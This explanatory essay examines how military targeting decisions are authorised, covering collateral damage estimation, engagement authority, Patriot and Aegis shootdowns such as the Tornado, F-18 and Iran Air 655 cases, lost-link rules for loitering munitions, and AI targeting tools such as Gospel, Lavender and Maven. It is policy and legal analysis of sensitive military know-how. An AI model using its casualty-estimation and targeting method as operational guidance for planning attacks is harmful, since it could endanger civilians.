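Suppose a planner proposes bombing a fuel depot beside a port. Analysts collect evidence of what the depot does, and a board checks that attacking it would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The depot then goes on a draft list that may contain more targets than the available aircraft can attack. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, approves the list or delegates that power to a subordinate. The squadrons receive their orders only after the list is approved.

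Intelligence agencies may object to the strike, for example by warning that the depot also supplies a hospital, but their objections do not limit the commander's authority. The staff judge advocate, a military lawyer, advises on the law and the rules of engagement but has no veto. A commander who ignores the lawyer's advice may be breaking the law.

Some decisions need another headquarters' consent. For example, a senior headquarters can restrict attacks on the enemy's mobile phone towers if friendly troops use the same network, even though the towers may be valid targets. A separate no-strike list covers places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Some places are on such lists for reasons of policy rather than law, and Germany wanted NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), to make this "crystal clear".

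### How expected harm moves the decision upwards

Target engagement authority is the power to approve an attack on a particular target, and it is held at a set level of command. *Autonomous weapons* (Ekelhof, 2018) explains that the level depends on the risk to civilians. If the risk is low, even a pilot may have discretion to strike without seeking further approval.

Staff express that risk in a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for lawyers and officials, reduces the method to five questions:

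1. Can I identify the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians would the attack kill or injure?
5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

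Analysts answer the fourth question by multiplying the affected area by the density of people in it and by a casualty factor, the share of those people whom the weapon would probably kill or injure. Suppose the bomb for the depot would affect 400 square metres of a nearby block of flats, with a casualty factor of one half. If the flats hold two people per 100 square metres by day and five at night, the estimate is four casualties by day and ten at night.

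The difference could determine who made the decision. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that the Pentagon has since replaced, used a "cutoff value" for civilian casualties. The president or the secretary of defense set this value, or a combatant commander did if they had not. With a cutoff of five, officers in the region could approve the daytime strike, but the night strike would count as "sensitive" and go to the secretary or the president for approval. Serious political consequences, or blast effects that might cross a border, could also make a target sensitive.

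A strike below the cutoff was still unlawful if the expected harm was excessive for a small military gain, and senior leaders could approve one above it, so the cutoff was not a permitted number of deaths. It gave staff a reason to look for a less harmful method, such as a delayed fuze, which lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes. It also gave hurried staff a reason to choose favourable assumptions, so it matters that the instruction required them to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind certain ways of reducing harm.

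The Pentagon later removed cutoff values from the method, according to Defense Daily, a trade publication. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights, told Defense Daily that the cutoff had been a "forcing mechanism" for discussing how much harm was acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its process was rigorous. The cutoff was crude, but everyone could tell when an estimate exceeded it. Under the 2018 doctrine, a strike still goes to the secretary or the president if the expected harm exceeds the regional command's criteria, so the protection depends on how clearly each command writes them. Officers still learn to estimate casualties, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Collateral Damage Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) includes a worksheet for it.

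No estimate covers everything that can go wrong. The 2009 briefing excluded weapon malfunctions, errors in delivery, changed tactics and unknown people passing through. The 2015 instruction called estimates "perishable" and told commanders not to treat them as an exact science. An estimate for the block of flats could be wrong an hour later if 50 people took shelter there.

### Planned targets and targets that appear

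The fuel depot is a planned target because staff knew about it early enough to study it and schedule an attack. A missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel is a target of opportunity. Someone has to find it, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to attack, engage it and assess the result, perhaps within minutes. The military calls this dynamic targeting. The same general standards apply as for the depot, but staff may know much less about the launcher. One aircraft with its own sensors and weapons may be able to carry out every step from finding the launcher to attacking it.

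Commanders save time by making some decisions beforehand. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 doctrine, only the joint force commander can designate targets as "time-sensitive" and accept a higher risk to attack them quickly. The authority to attack should then go to the command post that has the best information and a direct link to the crew. A general may therefore decide that mobile launchers are worth the extra risk days before a major decides that a particular vehicle is one.

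Planned attacks benefit from more study but may rely on older information. NATO allies also differ on when troops must confirm what they are attacking. In a reservation to NATO doctrine, Italy held that only dynamic targeting always requires identification during the execution phase. This would apparently allow troops attacking a planned target to rely on an earlier identification.

### The pilot in the cloud

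Ekelhof, who drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people involved in targeting, describes a planned strike in which the pilot decides very little. An F-16 flies through cloud and heavy rain at night to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound. Before take-off, staff confirm that the compound is a military target, recommend the bombs, choose the points they should hit and estimate that the risk to civilians is low. The pilot flies to the release area and presses a switch when the computer indicates the best moment. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis.

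Ekelhof argues that armed forces spread control over attacks across many people before autonomous weapons became a diplomatic issue. Planners set the aims, analysts study the target, lawyers advise, a commander approves, and the pilot delivers the bombs, so someone who looked only at the cockpit might conclude that no human really controlled the attack. She therefore thinks diplomats should ask how the whole organisation controls its critical decisions, and warns that rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law.

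She is right that a rule requiring the person at the trigger to see and judge every target would forbid many ordinary air strikes. But her example offers only limited support for autonomous weapons, because everyone in it was dealing with the same compound, so the pilot could rely on what the analysts knew about it. If a drone chooses its target after launch, the analysts may have studied only a type of vehicle and a map.

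The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical strike in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants. It points out that the public would ask about the operator and overlook the campaign planner who had authorised strikes in remote areas. The planner clearly shared in the decision, but how much control the planner had depends on whether "remote" meant a boundary the weapon could measure or just an impression that few people lived there.

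### What changes when a commander assigns an area

A commander who assigns a weapon to an area approves a description of a target and leaves the weapon to find something that matches it.

| | Planned target | Target of opportunity | Area and category |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person approves | This depot | This launcher | Any launcher in this area during this period |
| Who identifies the target | Analysts, often days earlier | A crew or staff, perhaps minutes earlier | The weapon's software, after launch |
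| What the harm estimate covers | The surroundings of a known aim point | The surroundings of a known position, with less time to check | Every place where the weapon might strike |
| Main weakness | The facts may have changed | People may be in too much of a hurry | Nobody has studied or seen the particular target |

An area mission gets neither the long study that precedes a planned strike nor the up-to-date check made before striking a target of opportunity. The criteria for identifying targets, which commanders set as general guidance in the first phase, become the last human decision about what the weapon may attack. The weapon also has to carry the no-strike list. In 2009, lawyers for the Joint Chiefs of Staff were told that staff updated and distributed such lists daily. A drone without a radio link would miss these updates, and could still treat a school as empty after families had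 taken shelter there that morning.

Estimating harm is also harder, because the usual method starts from where the weapon will strike. Suppose a drone searches ten square kilometres of woodland with one farm in it. An attack near the farm would cause eight civilian casualties, and an attack anywhere else would cause none. If 5% of the possible strike locations are near the farm, the average is 0.4 casualties per attack. A junior commander who may approve attacks with up to five expected casualties could authorise the mission if the decision is based on the average, but not if it is based on the worst case. The simplest solution is to exclude the land around the farm.

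Repeated attacks raise a similar problem. If each of six attacks in a mission would probably harm two civilians, none exceeds that commander's limit, but the mission would probably harm 12. Rules on engagement authority therefore need to specify whether the limit applies to each attack or to the whole mission. Otherwise a junior officer could give one order authorising a level of harm that would require a general's approval if it came from a single strike.

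### How limits keep the decision specific

Limits on area, target type and time can matter more than a last-minute intervention, as Just Security notes. In an illustrative case, a swarm of small drones comes across 100 civilian vehicles in 40 square kilometres over two hours and mistakes 2% of them for missile launchers, resulting in two wrongful attacks. If the commander cuts the area to 10 square kilometres and the time to 30 minutes, and traffic is even, the swarm comes across about six civilian vehicles. The expected rate is then about one wrongful attack in every eight missions.

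A time limit also forces someone to decide again. Four 30-minute missions allow as much searching as one two-hour mission, but they let the commander check before each launch whether the civilians are still away. The limit should depend on how long the facts behind the decision will hold. If a curfew keeps the roads clear until 6:00, permission should end before then, even if the drones' batteries would last longer.

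Limits on target type help only if the software can tell the types apart. Banning attacks on any vehicle within 200 metres of a road is cruder but may work better, because a drone can measure that distance.

A maximum number of attacks limits the harm to civilians if the test results turn out to be wrong. Suppose fog raises the swarm's error rate to 20%. On the original two-hour mission, the drones could attack 20 civilian vehicles. With a limit of two attacks, they could attack at most two before someone has to authorise more, although the limit doesn't make the first attack any more accurate.

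All of these limits have a military drawback, since a launcher can escape by driving across the boundary or waiting for the time to run out. But they also let the commander predict more confidently what the weapon will find. If scouts saw a launcher in a clearing five minutes ago and the drone may search only that clearing for the next three minutes, the order is close to ordering an attack on a known target. An order to search a whole province for a day permits the drone to attack whatever its software classifies as a launcher.

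### Can a commander meet Article 57 in advance?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which also requires weapons reviews, places duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must also refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate. The article also requires forces to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected.

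The duties can apply to several people at once, including a planner who chooses the search area and a commander who approves it. Switzerland ratified the protocol with a reservation meant to limit the duties to officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but withdrew it in 2005. A sergeant who decides where to send an armed drone may therefore have to meet them. The duties cannot be transferred to software, because the law binds states and people.

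The article does not specify how soon before impact the checks must happen, and lawyers disagree about whether a commander can complete them hours earlier. Those who think so can point to cruise missiles and Ekelhof's pilot, whose targets people verify well before the weapon arrives. The treaty requires only what is feasible. On their view, a well-informed commander has decided on one attack, even if it includes several strikes.

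The opposing argument is that the commander has to verify the objective, and cannot do so when the objective is a category such as "any launcher in this area". Nobody can check whether a particular vehicle is a launcher, or whether its crew is surrendering, before knowing which vehicle the weapon will strike. The military advantage may also be unknown, because destroying a launcher that is about to fire could save hundreds of lives, while destroying an abandoned one achieves almost nothing. If the law required human control over each individual attack, as the campaign group Article 36 wants, a commander could not treat a long series of strikes as one decision.

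Article 51 of the protocol also limits how broadly a commander can define an attack. It forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. This makes the single-attack argument much weaker in a town than in empty desert, though it does not settle every case involving a searching drone.

Whether advance approval is defensible depends on more than the number of hours. A commander could verify a warship far from any shipping lane several hours before a strike with more confidence than a lorry in a market five minutes before one. If the commander could also have sent scouts back just before launch, or used a drone with a working video link without much military disadvantage, relying on a three-hour-old report is hard to describe as doing everything feasible. Advance approval is easiest to defend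 when the relevant facts change slowly, the weapon can detect the changes that matter, and no better check is available.

### Preparing forces and using them

The United States separates the authority to prepare forces from the authority to use them. The Army, Navy and Air Force recruit, train and equip units. Combatant commanders direct those units in operations, under the president and the secretary of defense. The secretary of the Army can submit a type of drone for approval and buy thousands of them, but cannot order an attack on a depot with one.

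The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have some of the powers of an armed service, could make this division less clear. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth's promise to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service would also set up a component command.

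The command's approved mission, which Vincent quoted from a memo of November 30, is mostly about preparation. The command is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems. But it must also "deliver persistent combat power", which could mean supplying drone units to other commanders or directing attacks itself. The Senate committee's draft defence bill proposed a similar command for robotics, according to the Arms Control Association. That command would prepare forces, run joint training, develop doctrine and be responsible for "operational employment" through others.

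Special Operations Command already does both kinds of work. It trains forces and buys specialised equipment for them, but by law the regional commander commands their missions unless the president or the secretary of defense directs otherwise. If the new command followed that model, it might train a drone unit and send it to the Pacific, where the regional commander would decide who could approve its attacks and in which areas.

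The new command could still influence those attacks through its equipment and training. If its drones came with a default search time of two hours, and its instructors taught operators to accept the default, many missions would probably last two hours. The regional commander would be free to choose 30 minutes but might not realise that the default could be changed.

The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the new command ready for its first operations by October 1. It needs legislation to establish the command, so Congress could specify who would hold target engagement authority when the command's drones operate in another commander's region.

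## Who can stop an attack once it has begun?

Once someone with target engagement authority has approved an attack, whether anyone can stop it depends on how the crew has set the weapon and how many seconds remain. Air and missile defence has the longest record, because crews have worked with automatic firing for decades and governments have investigated some of their mistakes.

### What a crew can do in each mode

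Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist studying its crews. In semi-automatic mode, the operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. Aegis, which combines radar, computers and missiles on US warships, can also launch by itself under rules the crew has entered beforehand, but on the cruiser Vincennes in 1988 the captain had to turn a key first. The Phalanx gun has a "hold fire" setting that blocks its automatic mode.

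| System and setting | If the crew does nothing | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | No shot | Approve the shot, then abort the missile in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | It fires | Halt the engagement before launch, or abort the missile in flight |
| Patriot, automatic, launchers on standby | No shot | Bring the launchers to ready, which lets the system fire at once |
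| Aegis, as on the Vincennes | No shot | Turn the firing key |
| Phalanx, automatic, "hold fire" on | No shot | Release the hold |
| Phalanx, automatic, "hold fire" off | It fires | Stop the gun |

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was to leave its automatic mode off. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Hawley considered its logic too "brittle" for skies full of ordinary aircraft, because it handled ambiguous cases badly and gave operators few opportunities to influence it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Patriot had to intercept Iraqi ballistic missiles, a process too fast and complex for a person to direct step by step.

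Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to seven minutes for two Iraqi missiles, and the crew has only part of that time to act. The slides put the possible death toll in the thousands if the crew fails to fire at a real missile, and at fewer than ten if it shoots down a friendly aircraft. With tolls of 1,000 and 10, a crew would minimise expected deaths by firing whenever the chance of a real missile exceeded about 1%. If the object could instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the chance would have to exceed about 22%, so a setting that suits a battlefield may be reckless near an airport.

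### The Tornado, March 2003

Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's identification equipment should answer, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both people in the Tornado.

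The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found a long list of contributing factors:

- The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's ordinary descent matched them.
- The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show.
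- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it knew little about other traffic in the area.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry found that the crew launched the missile themselves. They could have refused, but nearly everything they could check in that minute supported the wrong conclusion. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The case shows that requiring an operator's consent gives weak protection when the operator has no independent source of information. The deaths cannot be blamed on automation alone, since a working reply from the Tornado would have prevented them.

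### The F-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each shot. By Hawley's account, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the launchers could not fire until someone brought them to ready.

Later in the same war, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

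The director had approved an attack without knowing it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and doubted that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. If they did not know, the right to abort was of little use, because they would have seen no reason to exercise it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Neither shooting therefore proves that automatic defence fails at its main task. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18% rate of friendly fire unacceptable.

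The board traced part of the problem to how heavily friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the war, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Its largely automatic procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack rather than to these conditions. The board recommended giving operators more control.

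An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) went further, recommending manual operation and urging the Army to avoid "autonomous fire units", which here seems to mean batteries cut off from headquarters. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Crews often have no time to ask a distant headquarters for permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the effect of the restriction was never tested.

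A crew's training matters as much as the system's mode. According to Hawley, the Army cut training after 1991 and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews. An Army general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its mode.

### The Vincennes, July 1988

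On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes that followed. Distances are in nautical miles, each about 1.85 kilometres.

| Minutes after take-off | Distance | What happened |
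|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | Aegis detected the airliner |
| 3 | 40 | The crew heard a report that it was an F-14 fighter |
| 4 | 28 | The captain told his headquarters he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; headquarters agreed but told him to warn it first |
| 5 | 20 | The captain held his fire, because the ship had detected none of a fighter's radar signals |
| 6 | 15 | Another warning went unanswered; a crew member then began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
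| 7 | 9 | The captain turned the key |

Two missiles hit the airliner, which had about 290 people aboard.

The ship's tapes show that Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft, which was climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. The F-14 label came from a single military signal, probably from another aircraft. The operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airport, and it did not follow the airliner automatically. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. The officer advising him on air threats had a small display that would have shown the climb, but accepted the spoken reports without looking at it.

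There are two explanations for the reports of a descent. Medical specialists who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a different error. The captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, but the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet. He was told that the track was descending, which was true of the jet. The two explanations are compatible, but the first calls for training and rest for the crew, and the second for software that warns people when a track number is reassigned.

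It is also uncertain how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. Crowe had initially told the public that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The American military conducted the inquiry itself, without the wreckage or the flight recorder.

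The captain also had little time left to fire, because the aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute. If he waited much longer, his missiles would be too late to protect the ship. He had already used two minutes by holding fire at 20 miles, against his adviser's recommendation. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides had judged the aircraft to be an airliner and was best placed to prevent the attack, but he had no formal part in the decision. He did not pass on his judgement because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

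The Vincennes is strong evidence that requiring a human act is not enough to prevent a mistaken attack. The ship shot down an airliner even though a trained captain had to turn a key first and the computer had the correct altitude. An automatic mode might not have prevented the attack either. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so it might have acted on the same wrong label.

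### A weapon that loses its link

In all three shootings, people were still in contact with their weapons, but the operator of a loitering munition may lose contact with it. Suppose an operator launches one at minute 0 to hunt a missile launcher, jamming permanently cuts the radio link at minute 12, and the weapon would strike at minute 19. The last abort point, after which nobody can prevent the strike, depends on the rule the weapon's designers chose for a lost link.

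| Rule | What the weapon does after minute 12 | Last abort point | What the operator has approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link, no attack | Breaks off, so there is no strike | Seconds before impact if the link had held; here the lost link itself ends the attack | One launcher, and only while the operator can watch |
| Approved target only | Continues towards the launcher the operator chose at minute 9 | Just before minute 12 | That launcher, as it looked before the link failed |
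| Free search | Keeps searching and picks a launcher at minute 17 | Just before minute 12 | Any launcher in the area |

The last abort point is the same under "approved target only" and "free search", but the operator knows far more at that point under "approved target only". At minute 12, an operator who has chosen a launcher can judge whether striking it is still right. Under "free search", the operator can judge only whether the area is still suitable, because the weapon will not select a target for another five minutes.

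If an ambulance parks beside the launcher at minute 14, only a "no link, no attack" rule protects it. But if the launcher is about to fire on a town at minute 20, the same rule prevents the weapon from stopping it, and an enemy who learns of the rule can stop every such weapon with a jammer. A compromise is to make permission to attack expire. If it expires at minute 15, the weapon can spend at most three minutes out of contact before it must break off.

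The operator will usually not know that the link will fail at minute 12, and an operator who plans a last look at minute 15 will never get it. If staff expect jamming beyond a river that the weapon crosses at minute 12, they should schedule the decision for minute 11. If they cannot predict the jamming, they should treat the launch as the last decision they can count on.

American policy has never required a weapon to hold fire whenever it loses its communications link. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite a Pentagon requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 rule, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost their link could still attack, but only targets that had already been approved. The 2023 directive no longer states this rule, but much of its effect survives in the definition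 of a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

In the 2023 text, the Department of Defense also counts some missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. That is reasonable for a ship in open water, but in the example, a lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel more than four and a half kilometres between minute 12 and minute 19, and another could take its place.

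### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Jamming has made lost links an everyday problem in Ukraine. Pilots steer small attack drones by video, and the signal often fails near the target, where enemy jammers are close and hills or buildings block the signal to a low-flying drone. Both sides have responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last stretch, even if the video cuts out.

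Jamming moves the final decision earlier. If a drone flying at 20 metres a second loses its link 800 metres from the target, the pilot, who could otherwise turn it away almost until impact, has to decide at least 40 seconds before. The picture is also worse at that distance. A lorry that would be 40 pixels wide on the screen at 200 metres is only 10 pixels wide at 800, which may be too few to distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one.

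Terminal guidance normally follows the "approved target only" rule, but a drone can depart from it in flight. If smoke hides the lorry and the software loses it, the drone can either break off or look for something similar. If it attacks the nearest similar shape, it is choosing its own target, even though its pilot had selected one. Russia's V2U drone was reportedly built to choose its own targets from the start. The armies do not publish how often their drones hit the wrong vehicle, so it is hard to test whether terminal guidance is more or less accurate than a pilot. It appeals to militaries because many jammed drones would hit nothing without it.

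### Judgement on the spot, or a faster machine?

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, argues for keeping the decision with a person at the scene. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he recalls a battle in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

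He does not conclude that a machine should have decided. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from behaviour and context, while software compares the image with patterns it has learned. He argues that more data will not fix this limitation, because close combat is chaotic and the enemy is trying to deceive. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in orderly airspace, and that software able to flag contradictions might have helped him in 2009.

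His own story can support the opposite case, because he was experienced, well equipped and on the spot, and he was still wrong. Machines do not get tired or start shouting, and Aegis correctly measured the airliner climbing while the crew reported that it was diving. Machines may also be the only defence fast enough against ballistic missiles.

But a consistent machine also repeats its mistakes. Any battery using Patriot's criteria could have made the same error with any friendly aircraft that descended in the same way without answering the identification signal. The shootings also weaken Ramos's concession about the sky. The air over Iraq and the Gulf was simpler than a city street, but it was full of friendly and civilian aircraft, and the systems there could not reliably tell them from threats.

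A commander does better to ask whether waiting will bring new information before it is too late to act. In the Tornado case, a short delay would probably have been enough to correct the label. When a real missile is seconds from a ship, waiting will bring no useful information before impact, so the crew should have decided beforehand when to leave the gun on automatic. Most ground combat is closer to the Tornado case than to the missile case, which favours Ramos's argument, though soldiers under fire cannot always wait either.

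Ramos's remark about flagging contradictions suggests a way to combine the two. Only a person could start an attack, but either the person or the software could hold it. If each would wrongly approve one in 20 attacks on friendly forces or civilians, and their errors were unrelated, both would approve only one in 400. On the Vincennes, a simple warning that the aircraft reported as descending was climbing might have been enough to stop the attack. The benefit shrinks if the operator follows the software without question, as the Tornado's attackers had been trained to do, because both checks then fail together. Unnecessary holds can also be dangerous. A ship under missile attack may not survive a few seconds' delay, though a platoon might.

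## How much do people decide when AI recommends the target?

The Patriot crews and the captain of the Vincennes had minutes at most to decide, because they believed an attack was on its way. Staff who work through a list of proposed targets usually have no such deadline. The time they spend on each target depends largely on how many their commanders want by the end of the day. Decision-support software makes the commanders' choice of that number more important, because it can propose targets far faster than people can check them.

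### From data to a request for approval

Programs differ and armies publish few details, but the work usually follows six steps:

1. The software gathers data, such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and old intelligence reports.
2. It picks out objects or people and links them to existing records. A building in a new photograph might match a database entry for a naval barracks.
3. It scores how well each candidate fits a pattern, such as a house that known fighters often visit.
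4. It ranks the candidates by the commander's priorities.
5. It suggests a weapon and a unit for each attack.
6. It sends a summary to a person, who approves the target, rejects it or asks for more information.

A target can rank high on the list even when the software has weak evidence for it. Suppose the software multiplies each target's fit score by a priority that the commander has set. A warehouse with a fit of 0.9 and a priority of 5 gets 4.5 points. A possible missile launcher with a fit of 0.6 and a priority of 10 gets 6 and ranks first. An officer who mistakes rank for certainty will check the launcher less carefully than the warehouse, although the launcher needs more checking.

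Mistakes in the second step are hard to catch in the sixth. If the database still lists a building as a barracks years after the sailors moved out, a sharp new photograph will still show a building at the recorded location. The officer sees a picture, a label and a score, and may not realise that the label and the score depend on the old record.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has used two such programs in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. In November 2023 the army wrote on its website that Gospel helped it produce targets quickly. Gospel gives a recommendation to a human researcher, and the army's stated goal was a complete match between the recommendation and the researcher's own identification. Such a match would be reassuring if researchers reached their answers independently, but it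 would also occur if they accepted every recommendation.

Aviv Kochavi, who commanded Israel's army until January 2023, told an Israeli newspaper that a target unit using AI had produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas people had once produced about 50 a year in Gaza. The army attacked half of the new targets, but Kochavi did not give an error rate.

The most serious claims come from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts the magazine +972 published in April 2024. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 10% did not belong to militant groups, then approved wide use of the list. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If the 10% rate held for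 the whole list, it included up to 3,700 people by mistake, though not everyone listed was necessarily attacked.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect" and attribute the problem to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

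The denial and the officers' accounts conflict most directly over the human check. Software that cross-references records about a person can do much of the work of identifying a militant, whatever the army calls it. But whether an analyst then spent 20 seconds or an hour checking is a factual question, and the army has not published records that would settle it. If Kahn and colleagues' explanation is right, the decision was made at a more senior level, but the check was no less important, because a lower confidence threshold sends analysts more mistakes.

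Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, take the reports from Gaza as evidence that such programs can increase harm to civilians by producing large numbers of targets. They think both programs could in principle pass a legal review, and that the problem is how the army used them. Their account relies on published reports, so it does not independently confirm the figures.

### Maven before the war with Iran

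Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Google left the project in 2018 after protests and the data company Palantir took over. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes officers planning strikes in the resulting Maven Smart System by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

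AI can make targeting much faster. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. The comparison is of how fast staff could process targets and does not show that they made fewer mistakes.

Air Force Times cites data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The software has since changed, so these figures are a poor guide to its performance in 2026, but they show why an army might want a person to check the results.

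Software sometimes detects things that people miss, but a person still has to work out what they are. In 2019 American forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, writes that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had overlooked. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off a third man's arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but who was in it remained in dispute. The survivor said that the men were farm workers on their way home, and the US military rejected his claim.

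### What officials have confirmed about 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that American forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (about 340 a day).

A Washington think tank estimated a similar pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after the first three weeks, according to Al-Monitor (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior officials as saying that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

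The Pentagon also reported that classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next, and that users at one point used about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) a day. These figures show heavy use but not what Maven was used for, since summarising a report and nominating a target both use tokens. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

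American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target could have taken longer than that, because many people worked in parallel and staff had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor. Nobody has published how many targets Maven proposed, how many of them reviewers rejected, or how long the reviews took.

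### The school at Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had been walled off from the base for years and had its own entrance.

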